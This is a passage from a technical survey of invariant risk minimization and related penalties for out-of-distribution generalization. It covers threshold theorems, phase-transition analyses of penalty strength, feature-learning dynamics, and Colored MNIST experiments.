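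The key condition is that every featurizer that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all environments. If a featurizer depends on anything besides the invariant features, Toyota and Fukumizu construct two possible environments in which the same feature value is linked to different labels. Such a featurizer is not invariant across all environments, so by the condition it is not invariant across the training environments either. Every featurizer that meets the training constraint therefore depends only on the invariant features, and minimizing the risk over these featurizers yields the best predictor.

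This result differs from the negative theorem mainly in what it assumes. The ball construction is a featurizer that is almost perfectly invariant in training but not elsewhere, and Toyota and Fukumizu assume that no featurizer is exactly invariant in training but not elsewhere. They know of no condition on the training environments that guarantees this in their general setting, so one cannot check the assumption for a given dataset. Their theorem also concerns the exact constraint, which IRMv1 only approximates.

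A more recent result explains why that approximation can be weak even without special geometry. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, consider any predictor whose total training loss is at most $\delta$ (a loss bound here, unrelated to the distance parameter above). If the gradient with respect to the final multiplier $w$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, then in every training environment

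$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2\le 2L\delta.$$

If the loss has a steep slope that changes slowly, a small step can reduce it a lot. A loss close to zero cannot fall much, so any predictor that fits the training data well has a small penalty, whichever features it uses.

Yoshida and Slavakis apply the result to similar environments, where an environmental feature can give a low loss in every environment. Similarity is their interpretation, and the theorem does not assume it. The theorem implies that the penalty would be small if a low-loss predictor relied on environmental features, but not that such a predictor does rely on them.

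In the worked example with the third environment, the exact constraint excludes the combined predictor, but that predictor's IRMv1 penalty under the logistic loss is only about 0.008. Its summed training loss is 0.16, against 1.07 for the invariant predictor, so it has the lower IRMv1 objective until the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 120. A network trained with a smaller weight could fail above the theorem's threshold without contradicting the theorem.

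All these results assume unlimited data, unlike the finite-sample theorem on interpolation in a later section. Lopez-Paz calls the practical IRM problem doubly underspecified because a learner sees only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. The threshold theorems address only the shortage of environments.

### Predictions for trained networks

The theorems lead to the following predictions, which an experimenter could check in a network by controlling the environments:

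1. **Threshold.** When the invariant features leave some uncertainty about the label, IRM should overtake ERM once the environments outnumber the environmental dimensions. Adding such dimensions should move the crossing point.
2. **Position.** An extra environment should help only if it breaks the coincidence that made a bad feature look invariant. If only the means differ, a weighted average of existing environments should not help.
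3. **Mechanism.** Below the threshold, a failed network should contain environmental features for which separately refitted final classifiers agree across the training environments and disagree in the test environment.
4. **Optimization.** Below the threshold, optimizing the objective more thoroughly should increase reliance on environmental features, even from a start at the invariant predictor.
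5. **Choice of objective.** If the covariances of the environmental features vary and the invariant features keep their distribution given the label, feature matching should need fewer environments than IRM.
6. **Label certainty.** If the invariant features determine the label, more environments should not help unless they widen the range of environmental features seen in training.
7. **Distance.** If a network learns the ball construction, it should ignore environmental features near the training environments, including exact reversals of them, and return to ERM's behaviour farther away.

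## Theory that adds learned features and gradient descent

The threshold theorems compare finished predictors, so they do not show which one a network would reach. A linear model with one adjustable weight per feature cannot show this for ERM either, because its training loss is convex and gradient descent reaches the same minimum from any starting point. A suitable model needs a featurizer with its own weights, so that a feature can start weak and then grow or fade. It also needs dynamics, meaning a description of how gradient descent changes those weights from a given starting point.

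Wang and colleagues use the smallest model of this kind. They write the predictor's weight on a feature as a product, $\beta=w\theta$, where $w$ sets how strongly the featurizer passes the feature on and $\theta$ is the final classifier's weight. ($\beta$ is no longer the V-REx penalty weight.) With half the squared error as the loss, the risk is $L_0-a\beta+\frac m2\beta^2$, where $a=\mathbb E[XY]$ measures how well the feature $X$ predicts the label $Y$, $m$ is $\mathbb E[X^2]$, and $L_0$ is the risk without the feature.

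If training adjusted $\beta$ directly, the slope of the loss at $\beta=0$ would be $-a$, and any feature correlated with the label would enter the predictor. With the product $\beta=w\theta$, the slope with respect to $w$ is $-a\theta$, which is almost zero when $\theta$ is small, so the two weights have to amplify each other. Weight decay, the penalty $\frac\mu2(w^2+\theta^2)$, prevents this growth if $|a|\le\mu$. A predictive feature can therefore go unlearned, which cannot happen when the learner only weights features it already has.

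### Removing a feature or shrinking it

Wang and colleagues then add two penalties on differences between environments:

$$F(w,\theta)=\Big[L_0-a\,w\theta+\tfrac m2(w\theta)^2\Big]+\tfrac\mu2\big(w^2+\theta^2\big)+\tfrac\gamma2\Big[\lambda_2\,w^2+\lambda_4\,(w\theta)^2\Big]$$

The first bracket is the risk, the middle term is weight decay and the last bracket holds the new penalties.

The sensitivity $\gamma$ measures how much the feature changes between environments. The parameter $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of a quadratic penalty, which multiplies two weights together, and $\lambda_4$ sets the strength of a quartic penalty, which multiplies four.

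When both weights are tiny, a product of four is negligible beside a product of two. The benefit of the feature, $-a\,w\theta$, has two factors, so only the quadratic penalty can compete with it near zero. The terms with two factors add up to a positive number for all small weights exactly when $\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)>a^2$. Zero is then a stable resting point, and training removes the feature. For $|a|>\mu$, this happens above the critical strength

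$$\lambda_{2,c}=\frac{a^2/\mu-\mu}{\gamma}.$$

The quartic strength does not appear in this condition, so a quartic penalty cannot stop a feature from growing. It only limits how far the feature grows. Setting both derivatives of $F$ to zero gives

$$(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)\,w=\theta\,(a-B\beta),\qquad \mu\,\theta=w\,(a-B\beta),\qquad B=m+\lambda_4\gamma.$$

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling $w\theta$ leaves $(a-B\beta)^2=\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)$, and hence the final weight, which Wang and colleagues call the loading:

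$$|\beta^\star|=\frac{\max\{|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)},\,0\}}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}$$

Suppose two features are equally predictive, with $a=0.5$ and $m=1$, and weight decay is $\mu=0.1$. One is environmental, with sensitivity $\gamma=1$, and the other is nearly invariant, with $\gamma=0.1$. Without a penalty, both have a loading of $0.5-0.1=0.4$. The critical strength is $(2.5-0.1)/1=2.4$ for the environmental feature and $(2.5-0.1)/0.1=24$ for the nearly invariant one.

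| Penalty strength | Quadratic, $\gamma=1$ | Quadratic, $\gamma=0.1$ | Quartic, $\gamma=1$ | Quartic, $\gamma=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

A quadratic penalty with any strength between 2.4 and 24 removes the environmental feature and keeps the other at a reduced weight. The quartic penalty never completely removes either feature.

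Such a window need not exist. The critical strength grows with the square of the signal $a$, so a weakly predictive invariant feature can disappear before the environmental one. With $a=0.15$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the invariant feature's critical strength is 1.25, about half that of the environmental feature. A perfectly invariant feature has $\gamma=0$ and no critical strength.

The approach comes from Lev Landau's theory of phase transitions, which explains how a magnet loses its magnetization at a critical temperature. Here, $w$ corresponds to the magnetization and $\lambda_2$ to the temperature. The formulas above are exact for this objective. Wang and colleagues prove that the same description holds close to a transition for other smooth losses and for finite networks, provided that only one direction in weight space becomes unstable there.

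They classify existing objectives by expanding each one around zero. Matching feature means across environments is quadratic, as is CORAL when it matches both means and covariances. CORAL restricted to covariances is quartic, and so is Fishr, which matches the variances of per-example gradients. V-REx is quartic if all environments have the same risk before the model has learned anything. Otherwise it also has a quadratic term, which can suppress or promote a feature. This term may matter in problems like the cause-and-effect example, where label noise differs between environments.

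### Why IRMv1 paths rise and then drop

For this model the IRMv1 penalty, averaged over environments, is

$$\overline{(q_e\beta^2-c_e\beta)^2}=\overline{c_e^2}\,\beta^2-2\,\overline{c_eq_e}\,\beta^3+\overline{q_e^2}\,\beta^4,$$

where $c_e$ and $q_e$ are the values of $\mathbb E[XY]$ and $\mathbb E[X^2]$ in environment $e$, and a bar denotes an average. Since $\beta$ is itself a product of two weights, the three terms have orders four, six and eight. IRMv1 is therefore quartic to leading order, and for a feature that predicts the label in the same direction everywhere, the sixth-order term is negative.

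The negative term matters because each environment's penalty is zero at two points, $\beta=0$ and that environment's own best weight $c_e/q_e$, and rises to a peak between them. The penalty pushes feature weights smaller than the one at the peak towards zero, and larger weights towards the value that suits the environments best.

The leading coefficient also does little to separate invariant from environmental features. Suppose $q_e=1$ in both of two environments, and $c_e$ is 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other for an environmental feature, but 0.5 in both for an invariant feature. Then $\overline{c_e^2}$ is 0.26 for the environmental feature and 0.25 for the invariant one, so IRMv1 suppresses them almost equally near zero. For V-REx with equal initial risks, the corresponding coefficient is the variance of $c_e$, which is 0.01 for the environmental feature and 0 for the invariant one.

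The next table gives the loading that gradient descent with small steps converges to for each feature on its own, with weight decay 0.1.

| IRMv1 penalty weight | Environmental feature, from tiny weights | Environmental feature, from the ERM solution | Invariant feature, from tiny weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 11 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
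| 100 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

A small penalty increases reliance on the environmental feature, because weight decay had held the feature below its best weight. At a penalty weight of about 10.4, a stationary point appears below the hump, and training from tiny weights stops there. The same happens to the invariant feature at about 11.7, so the useful range of penalty weights is very narrow. Training from the ERM solution never crosses the hump, however large the penalty. If the correlations $c_e$ varied more, with a standard deviation above about 35% of their mean, the averaged penalty would have no hump to trap training.

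Wang and colleagues use these signs to predict non-monotonic paths and sharp drops for IRM, and their two-feature experiments produced non-monotonic paths. They also measured how many gradient steps a slightly disturbed solution needs to recover. For quadratic penalties, this number grows without limit as the penalty strength approaches its critical value, so a run that stops early can misjudge where a feature disappears. For IRM, the number peaks at a finite value. The predicted and measured step counts differed by less than 0.6% in the product model.

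### Tests in ReLU networks and on digits

The main experiments use one stable feature, one shortcut and four noise inputs. The shortcut's mean and its correlation with the label vary across four training environments, and the correlation reverses at test time. Wang and colleagues first trained the product model and then standard ReLU networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 32 units. Since a ReLU network has no single weight per feature, they measured how strongly its output responds to a small change in each input.

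The qualitative pattern persisted at all three depths. Mean matching and full CORAL suppressed the shortcut at a finite strength, while the quartic objectives reduced it gradually without eliminating it. Depth affected the strengths at which these changes occurred and the behaviour at very large strengths. The order of a penalty is thus a fair guide to the shape of the path in these networks, but a practitioner would still have to search for the right strength.

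With 256 examples per environment, the penalties damaged the stable feature at lower strengths than with 8,192, because a small sample makes an invariant feature look slightly variable. The feature's measured sensitivity under mean matching was 0.0286 with 256 examples and 0.00053 with 8,192, although the true value is zero. With the experiment's signal of 0.6 and weight decay of 0.2, the formula then gives critical strengths of roughly 56 and 3,000. Limited data therefore lowers the upper limit of the window, an effect that does not appear in any analysis with exact risks.

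A further test used MNIST images of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 390 units had to learn from the pixels to tell digits below five from the rest, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The shortcut was a bright marker in one corner that agreed with the label in most training images but contradicted it in most test images. The scores below are AUC values, the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Because of the flipped labels, a classifier that identified every digit correctly would score 0.75 on the test set. The penalized rows are selected points on longer paths.

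| Digit images | Objective and strength | Response to marker, relative to ERM | AUC for the true digit class | AUC at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every environment | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same | Mean matching, $10^6$ | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Same | V-REx, $3\times10^4$ | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same | Fishr, $3\times10^7$ | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different but matched | ERM | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
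| Different but matched | V-REx, $10^3$ | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different but matched | Fishr, $10^6$ | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Different but matched | Fishr, $10^7$ | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When all environments contained the same digit images, several objectives nearly eliminated the marker and kept the digit. IRM was less successful and damaged the digit feature earlier. When the environments contained different images, matched for overall appearance, removal of the marker overlapped much more with loss of the digit. The second setup is closer to practice, but it also had a quarter as many training images per environment (10,840 against 43,370), so the greater overlap could come from the mismatched images, the smaller sample, or both.

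Wang and colleagues also consider features that are useful only in combination. In their example, one input contains the stable signal plus a background that varies between environments, and another contains the same background with the opposite sign, so the sum of the inputs is stable although neither input is stable alone. Penalizing each input separately destroyed this combination. A penalty that used the full matrix of sensitivities preserved it and removed the shortcut, but the researchers supplied that matrix themselves. They note that a finite number of training environments does not determine the matrix uniquely without further assumptions.

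The theory's largest limitation is that it leaves out feature discovery. It covers only a few predictive directions that the experimenter can identify in advance. The MNIST network learns to recognize the digit's shape, but the formulas do not describe how.

### What IRMv1 can add to features from ERM

The hump in the IRMv1 penalty suggests that a heavily penalized network might never learn anything. A theorem in Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, establishes this for a small convolutional network. (The method of iterative feature matching is by a different Chen.) Each input has two patches, like two regions of an image:

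$$x_1=y\,(r\,v_1+r_e\,v_2),\qquad x_2=\text{Gaussian noise}$$

The direction $v_1$ is the invariant feature and $v_2$ is the environmental one. The sign $r$ is $-1$ with a fixed probability $\alpha$, in which case the invariant feature points to the wrong label. The sign $r_e$ is $-1$ with a probability $\alpha_e$ that depends on the environment. The network applies the same filters to both patches and sums the results with fixed output weights. The filters start small and random, and the analysis tracks how much of $v_1$ and $v_2$ they learn under gradient descent.

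For ERM, the analysis assumes a linear activation, two environments, many examples, little noise, and an environmental feature that is the more reliable of the two on average. The network then learns both features, and the environmental one grows faster at every step. In the running example, the invariant feature is wrong 25% of the time and the environmental one 10% and 20%. Near the start, each feature grows in proportion to its average agreement with the label, which gives a ratio of 0.5 to 0.7. With negligible noise, the recursion in the proof settles at these weights in the log-odds:

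$$\log\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx1.10\ \text{(invariant)},\qquad \log\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx1.73\ \text{(environmental)}$$

When the two features disagree, the environmental one always wins. The network has learned the invariant feature but never decides by it.

Chen, Huang and colleagues think this explains why retraining only the final classifier on suitable data can restore good performance. Their linear case supports that explanation less well than it appears to, because every filter gains the same amounts of $v_1$ and $v_2$, apart from a sign, so the filters all compute nearly the same mixture. A new final layer could separate the two features only through the small random differences that remain from initialization.

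They prove three results for IRMv1:

- **From a random start.** If the penalty weight is large enough, the penalty falls to nearly zero and the network learns neither feature. With an initial scale of 0.01 and two environments, the stated condition on the weight is about 35 or more, and their simulation used $10^8$. The theorem holds for any number of environments and allows smooth nonlinear activations.
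- **After ERM has converged.** With a linear activation, the next IRMv1 step increases the invariant feature and decreases the environmental one.
- **After ERM has learned the invariant feature poorly.** If ERM has acquired almost none of it but a substantial amount of the environmental one, the next step reduces the invariant feature further.

The improvement after convergence occurs because the ERM weight of 1.73 is a compromise between the best weights in the two environments, 2.20 and 1.39. The predictor is therefore underconfident in one environment and overconfident in the other, and relying less on the environmental feature corrects both errors. In this model, IRMv1 reweights features that ERM has already learned and does not create new ones. Training with ERM before applying the penalty should therefore help, provided ERM has learned the invariant feature.

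Adding environments can fix the failure in the threshold theorem, but not the failure from a random start. The predictor that always outputs zero has no penalty and lies close to where training begins. The risk term would rule out that predictor at the exact optimum, but the penalty dominates the risk term during training.

The positive and negative results after pretraining describe only a single step, so they do not show where longer training would end. With a linear activation, the network is also a linear model in a different parameterization, as Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue from earlier work that ERM with nonlinear activations behaves similarly early in training. They vary only how strongly each feature correlates with the label and leave out how hard the feature is to compute.

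### A shortcut learned before the signal

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies how difficult a feature is to learn. The inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, so it depends on whether they differ. Neither number predicts the label on its own, so no linear predictor can use them, and the network has to construct the feature. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label except in a minority of examples, whose share is $\nu$. The remaining numbers are noise.

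The model is a two-layer ReLU network, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers on fresh random examples at every step. The objective is ERM with the logistic loss, with no environments or invariance penalty.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, if $\nu$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, the network ends up following the shortcut. Its accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority as $d$ grows. This holds even after roughly the number of steps that would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. Training passes through three phases:

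1. In a very short opening phase, the sign of each neuron's weight on the shortcut comes to match the sign of its output weight.
2. The shortcut then grows exponentially. The XOR feature can grow at a similar rate per step, but the additional push it receives is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, so it is far behind when the shortcut takes over.
3. The network now classifies the majority with large margins, so those examples contribute almost no gradient. The XOR feature stops growing because there is hardly any error left for it to correct.

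The outcome can differ if the minority share stays constant as $d$ grows, because the minority examples eventually halt the shortcut's growth while the XOR feature keeps receiving a gradient. In simulations with $d=100$ and a large enough minority, some neurons learned XOR later in training while others kept the shortcut. This separation differs from the uniform mixture in the linear convolutional model.

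A full proof for this case is missing, but LaBonte and Muthukumar derive an idealized formula for how long the XOR feature takes to catch up with the shortcut in one neuron. I applied it with the shortcut starting at its resting level, the XOR feature starting at size 0.01, and the learning rate of 0.05 from their simulations. The XOR feature then takes about 250 steps to catch up when the minority share is 10%, about 1,200 at 1%, and about 8,100 at 0.1%.

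These results bear indirectly on invariance penalties. If ERM has followed the shortcut and barely formed the XOR feature, a penalty that only reweights existing features can do little to strengthen that feature. It can remove the shortcut, but the network may then have nothing left to predict with. The penalty may also be too small in training to reveal the problem. If the minority is tiny in every training environment, the shortcut gives a low loss in all of them, and Yoshida and Slavakis's bound then implies a small IRMv1 penalty, although the penalty can be large in a test environment. The proof does not address whether a moderate penalty applied from the start would help the XOR feature catch up.

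### Which idealizations remain

| Model | Idealizations it lifts | Idealizations it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Product model of Wang and colleagues | Training adjusts the strength of each feature. The penalty has finite weight. The theory describes gradient descent near a solution. | The inputs already contain a few identifiable features. The loading formulas assume exact averages. |
| Convolutional model of Chen, Huang and colleagues | The analysis follows gradient descent from a random start on a finite sample. The features are binary. | The two features are fixed, separate directions in the input. The output layer does not train. Most results need a linear activation and plentiful data. |
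| XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar | The network has to build a nonlinear feature, and both layers train from a random start. | Fresh examples at every step rule out memorization. There is one shortcut and no invariance penalty. The proof needs a vanishing minority. |

Among these proofs, only the theorem on IRMv1 with a large penalty weight covers training a penalized network with nonlinear activations from random initialization, and that network learns neither feature.

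## Toy problems rebuilt as image tasks for trained networks

Most of the networks in the previous section received their features as separate inputs. In a harder test, the experimenter encodes the features of a toy problem in images, as in the earlier example of digits with a corner marker, so an ordinary network has to extract them from the pixels. The experimenter still sets how reliable each feature is in each environment, and so knows what the theory predicts.

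### Colored MNIST and its two-bit version

Arjovsky and colleagues built the best-known task of this kind, Colored MNIST, from the MNIST digits:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other. A random 25% of the labels are then flipped.
2. Each image gets the color, red or green, that goes with its label. The color is then flipped with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments, and 0.9 in the test environment.

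The digit is the invariant feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. The color agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time at test. A classifier that uses only the color is therefore right 85% of the time on average in training and 10% at test.

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on this task. With ERM, its accuracy was 89.1% in training and 19.6% at test. Digit and color together allow at most 85% accuracy in training, so the ERM network must also have memorized some of the flipped labels. With IRMv1, accuracy was 71.4% in training and 67.6% at test, the latter close to the 71.6% test accuracy of the same network trained on grayscale images.

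Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The bit $X_1$ represents the digit and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$. The bit $X_2$ represents the color and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment. Each environment is a pair $(\alpha,\beta_e)$. Colored MNIST has training environments (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2) and test environment (0.25, 0.9).

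With half the squared error as the loss, the ERM predictor relies on the color and has a test loss of 0.985. Exact IRM gives $0.5X_1$, which has a loss of 0.375 in every environment. The relaxed version of IRM that underlies IRMv1 gives the same predictor, so the two-bit model is consistent with IRMv1's good results in the network.

### A failure that more environments cannot fix

The relaxed version restricts the final classifier to linear functions. It requires only that rescaling the whole prediction cannot lower the risk in any training environment, a weaker condition than full invariance.

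Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, worked out what the weaker condition allows in the two-bit model. Write $a=1-2\alpha$ and $b_e=1-2\beta_e$ for the correlations of digit and color with the label. A predictor $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$ meets the condition in environment $e$ if

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e=w_1a+w_2b_e.$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves $2w_1w_2a=w_2$. One possibility is $w_2=0$, which gives the digit predictor $aX_1$ and the predictor that is always zero. The other is

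$$w_1=\frac{1}{2a},\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

These two extra solutions use the color. They exist only if $a^2>\tfrac12$, meaning the digit disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). In Colored MNIST it does so 25% of the time, so these solutions don't exist.

Kamath and colleagues give an example inside it, with training environments (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25) and test environment (0.1, 0.9).

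| Predictor | Weight on digit | Weight on color | Loss at (0.1, 0.2) | Loss at (0.1, 0.25) | Test loss at (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.800 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The losses are the published ones, although the ERM weights imply a test loss of 0.30, not 0.28. This does not affect the ranking. Linear IRM relies on the color more than ERM does and has the higher test loss. IRMv1's weight on the color rises steadily from the ERM value to the linear IRM value as the penalty weight grows.

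In this example the digit is the more reliable feature, so every predictor in the table except the last has the same sign as $X_1$. These predictors therefore make the same classifications and have the same accuracy. The failure is only misplaced confidence, so an experiment that reports only accuracy could miss it.

Adding environments does not help, because the condition is linear in $\beta_e$. If it holds for two values of $\beta_e$, it holds for all of them, including the test value of 0.9. The color-using predictor is therefore perfectly scaled even in the test environment, where it does badly. When digit and color both point to $+1$, it outputs 0.96, but the average label is 0. When the digit points to $+1$ and the color to $-1$, it outputs 0.29, but the average label is 0.98. The first output is too high and the second too low, and these errors cancel exactly in the derivative with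 respect to a single multiplier. Exact IRM would reject this predictor because it compares the average label separately for each output.

Extra environments can still change which of the permitted predictors has the lowest training risk. In the example, linear IRM selects the color-using predictor when the average of $\beta_e$ over the training environments is below about 0.29, and the digit predictor when it is between 0.29 and 0.71. Training on any number of environments with $\beta_e$ below 0.28 therefore gives the same result. In the Gaussian model, the result depends on a coincidence that a new environment can break, but here it does not.

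The logistic loss fails similarly, for instance with training environments (0.05, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.2), but only if the digit disagrees with the label less than 7.7% of the time.

### The same failure in a network

To test whether the failure also occurs in a network, Kamath and colleagues generated Colored MNIST images with the flip rates of their example. They used the architecture of the original experiment, a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers that receives the red and green channels of a 14 × 14 image. They trained it with the squared loss for 501 steps.

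They repeated the experiment 100 times with different training splits and random hyperparameters. Layers had 64 to 511 units, the final penalty weight lay between 100 and a million, and the learning rate, weight decay and penalty schedule also varied. Arjovsky and colleagues had selected hyperparameters partly by performance in the test environment for IRMv1, but not for ERM. Comparing whole distributions of results removes this advantage for IRMv1.

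On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM, though it did not quite match the best invariant predictor. With the new flip rates, the two methods had about the same test loss. For both methods, the run with the lowest training objective had a test loss of about 0.5, no better than always predicting zero. The two-bit model predicts that linear IRM will do worse than ERM, with a test loss of 0.38 compared with about 0.3. Both networks did worse than predicted, and ERM was further from its predicted loss.

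The network reproduced part of the predicted outcome. The effect of IRMv1 also changed with the flip rates in the predicted direction, helping outside the failure range but not inside it. However, the two tasks differ in how reliable both the digit and the color are, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the 14.6% cutoff.

Kamath and colleagues suspected that the network differs from the toy model because digit and color are entangled in its input. The same digit reaches one set of input units when it is red and another when it is green, so the first layer has to learn that the two patterns are the same shape. They therefore built a second network, closer to the two-bit model, in which one branch reduces the grayscale image to a single number, another reduces the color to a single number, and a small network with eight hidden units combines them. IRMv1's disadvantage relative to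 ERM was more visible with this architecture.

The failure was clearest when the roles of the features were also swapped, making color invariant and the digit environmental. The swap matters for a network because it can read the color perfectly but has to learn to recognize digits. In the two-bit model, the features are interchangeable bits, so the swap has no effect. The failure was generally harder to see with the logistic loss, though it was again more evident when color was the invariant feature.

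A rough calculation, which Kamath and colleagues do not make, suggests why the swap matters. Suppose the network misreads the digit class in a share $\varepsilon$ of the images. If the digit is the invariant feature, the network's reading of it disagrees with the label with probability $0.1+0.8\varepsilon$. This passes the 14.6% cutoff when $\varepsilon$ is about 6%, beyond which the bad solution no longer exists. If color is the invariant feature, $\alpha$ stays at 0.1 and misreading only weakens the environmental feature. The bad solution then keeps the lower training risk until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 11.5%. In the logistic example with the digit invariant, an $\varepsilon$ of 3% is enough to remove the bad solution.

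The grayscale networks of Choe and colleagues suggest realistic rates of misreading digits. They misclassified about 2% of test images when no labels were flipped. With a quarter of the labels flipped, their accuracy was 71.6%, which corresponds to misreading about 7% of the digits. With 10% of the labels flipped, the rate would probably fall between these two, near the edge of the failure range. The calculation can only be part of the explanation, because it treats the network's reading of the digit as a single bit and uses error rates from test images, whereas the penalty acts on training images.

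Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that entanglement can also damage ERM. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and added a line to the third color channel of every image, regardless of its class. When they made the line brighter at test time, the accuracy of a ResNet (a standard deep image network) fell by at least 27%. The third channel also contained a faint copy of the photograph, and the network had learned to use the channel as a whole. When they erased that copy, brightening the line did not reduce accuracy.

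Separating the features can therefore hurt or help, depending on the method and the comparison. It removed ERM's weakness in the CIFAR-10 task, but in the digit task it made IRMv1 do worse than ERM. ERM's poor result with entangled features may have hidden the predicted difference between the methods in that task.

### How much the environments have to differ

In the two-bit model, any difference between the training environments is enough to identify the exactly invariant predictors. Choe and colleagues tested how the size of that difference affects a trained network by widening the gap between the two environments while keeping the average color-flip rate at 0.2. IRMv1 did better than ERM once there was any gap, and better than guessing once the gap reached 0.05. Its accuracy kept rising with the gap and approached that of the grayscale network.

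The improvement is gradual because the penalty has finite weight. In the two-bit model with squared loss, the gradients of the ERM predictor are proportional to the gap, so the penalty is proportional to the gap squared. The invariant predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only when the penalty weight exceeds about $1.1/\text{gap}^2$, which is 27 for a gap of 0.2 and about 11,000 for a gap of 0.01. Choe and colleagues used a weight of 10,000, which should be enough for gaps just above 0.01. Their networks needed a somewhat larger gap to beat guessing, but the loss was also different, so the comparison is approximate.

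Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, derive a similar dependence for limited data. In a linear-Gaussian model whose environments shift the means of the environmental features, the number of examples needed to find the invariant features is inversely proportional to the square of the largest shift. They conclude that a few very different environments can help more than many similar ones. However, a large shift in one feature is not enough if other combinations of features barely change.

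Choe and colleagues also let the digit's reliability vary between the two training environments, which violates the assumption behind IRM. They set the color-flip rates to 0.2 and 0.1 and moved the two label-flip rates apart, keeping their average at 0.25. An exact constraint would then reject the digit as well as the color, but IRMv1 tolerated a small difference. With label-flip rates 0.05 apart, it reached 70.4% accuracy, slightly more than the 66.2% it reached with equal rates. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the label-flip rates were 0.1 apart, the same gap as the color-flip rates, and moved towards the ERM result at larger gaps. IRMv1 in effect relied on whichever feature varied less, even though color was the better predictor in training. This tolerance comes from using a penalty instead of a strict constraint, so it does not appear in theorems about the constraint.

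Their other variations produced the following test accuracies.

| Task | ERM | IRMv1 | Grayscale network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Colored MNIST | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Less reliable colors (flip rates 0.45 and 0.35) | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| No flipped labels | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |
| Five classes and five colors | 41.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| Ten classes and ten colors | 39.2% | 58.6% | 71.9% |

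ERM beat IRMv1 only when there were no flipped labels, even though Choe and colleagues trained IRMv1 for 20 times as many steps in that case. The two-bit failure also requires reliable digits, but it does not occur when no labels are flipped, because the digit predictor then has zero loss in the two-bit model and linear IRM selects it. Choe and colleagues suggest that the environments differed too little relative to the strong link between digit and label. This is compatible with two results from the section on Gaussian models. The constraint can become ineffective when the invariant features determine the label, and the IRMv1 penalty is small for any predictor with a low loss. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

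*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on a different version of the task, in which each label has two colors. It divided the images either into four environments with fixed colors or into two environments with color ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. With the original IRM code, IRM did no better than ERM, while a grayscale network worked perfectly. If the labels shared no colors, color determined the label in every training environment. The ratios would then vary, but the relation between color and label would not, so IRM would have nothing to penalize.

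Colored MNIST also keeps the two classes equally common in every environment. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, reports that IRM can do much worse when the environment strongly influences both the class and the environmental features, as in a country with mostly cows and mostly grass. Good results on Colored MNIST may not carry over to such data.

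### Color is a single environmental dimension

Success on Colored MNIST with two environments neither contradicts nor tests the threshold theorem. None of these papers makes the comparison. The theorem is usually cited as requiring very many environments, but it requires only one more than the number of environmental dimensions. The red-or-green color is a single dimension, regardless of how many pixels carry it, so the threshold is two. The theorem's Gaussian assumptions do not hold for a binary color, but the count agrees with the two-bit model, where two environments are also enough to identify the exactly invariant predictors.

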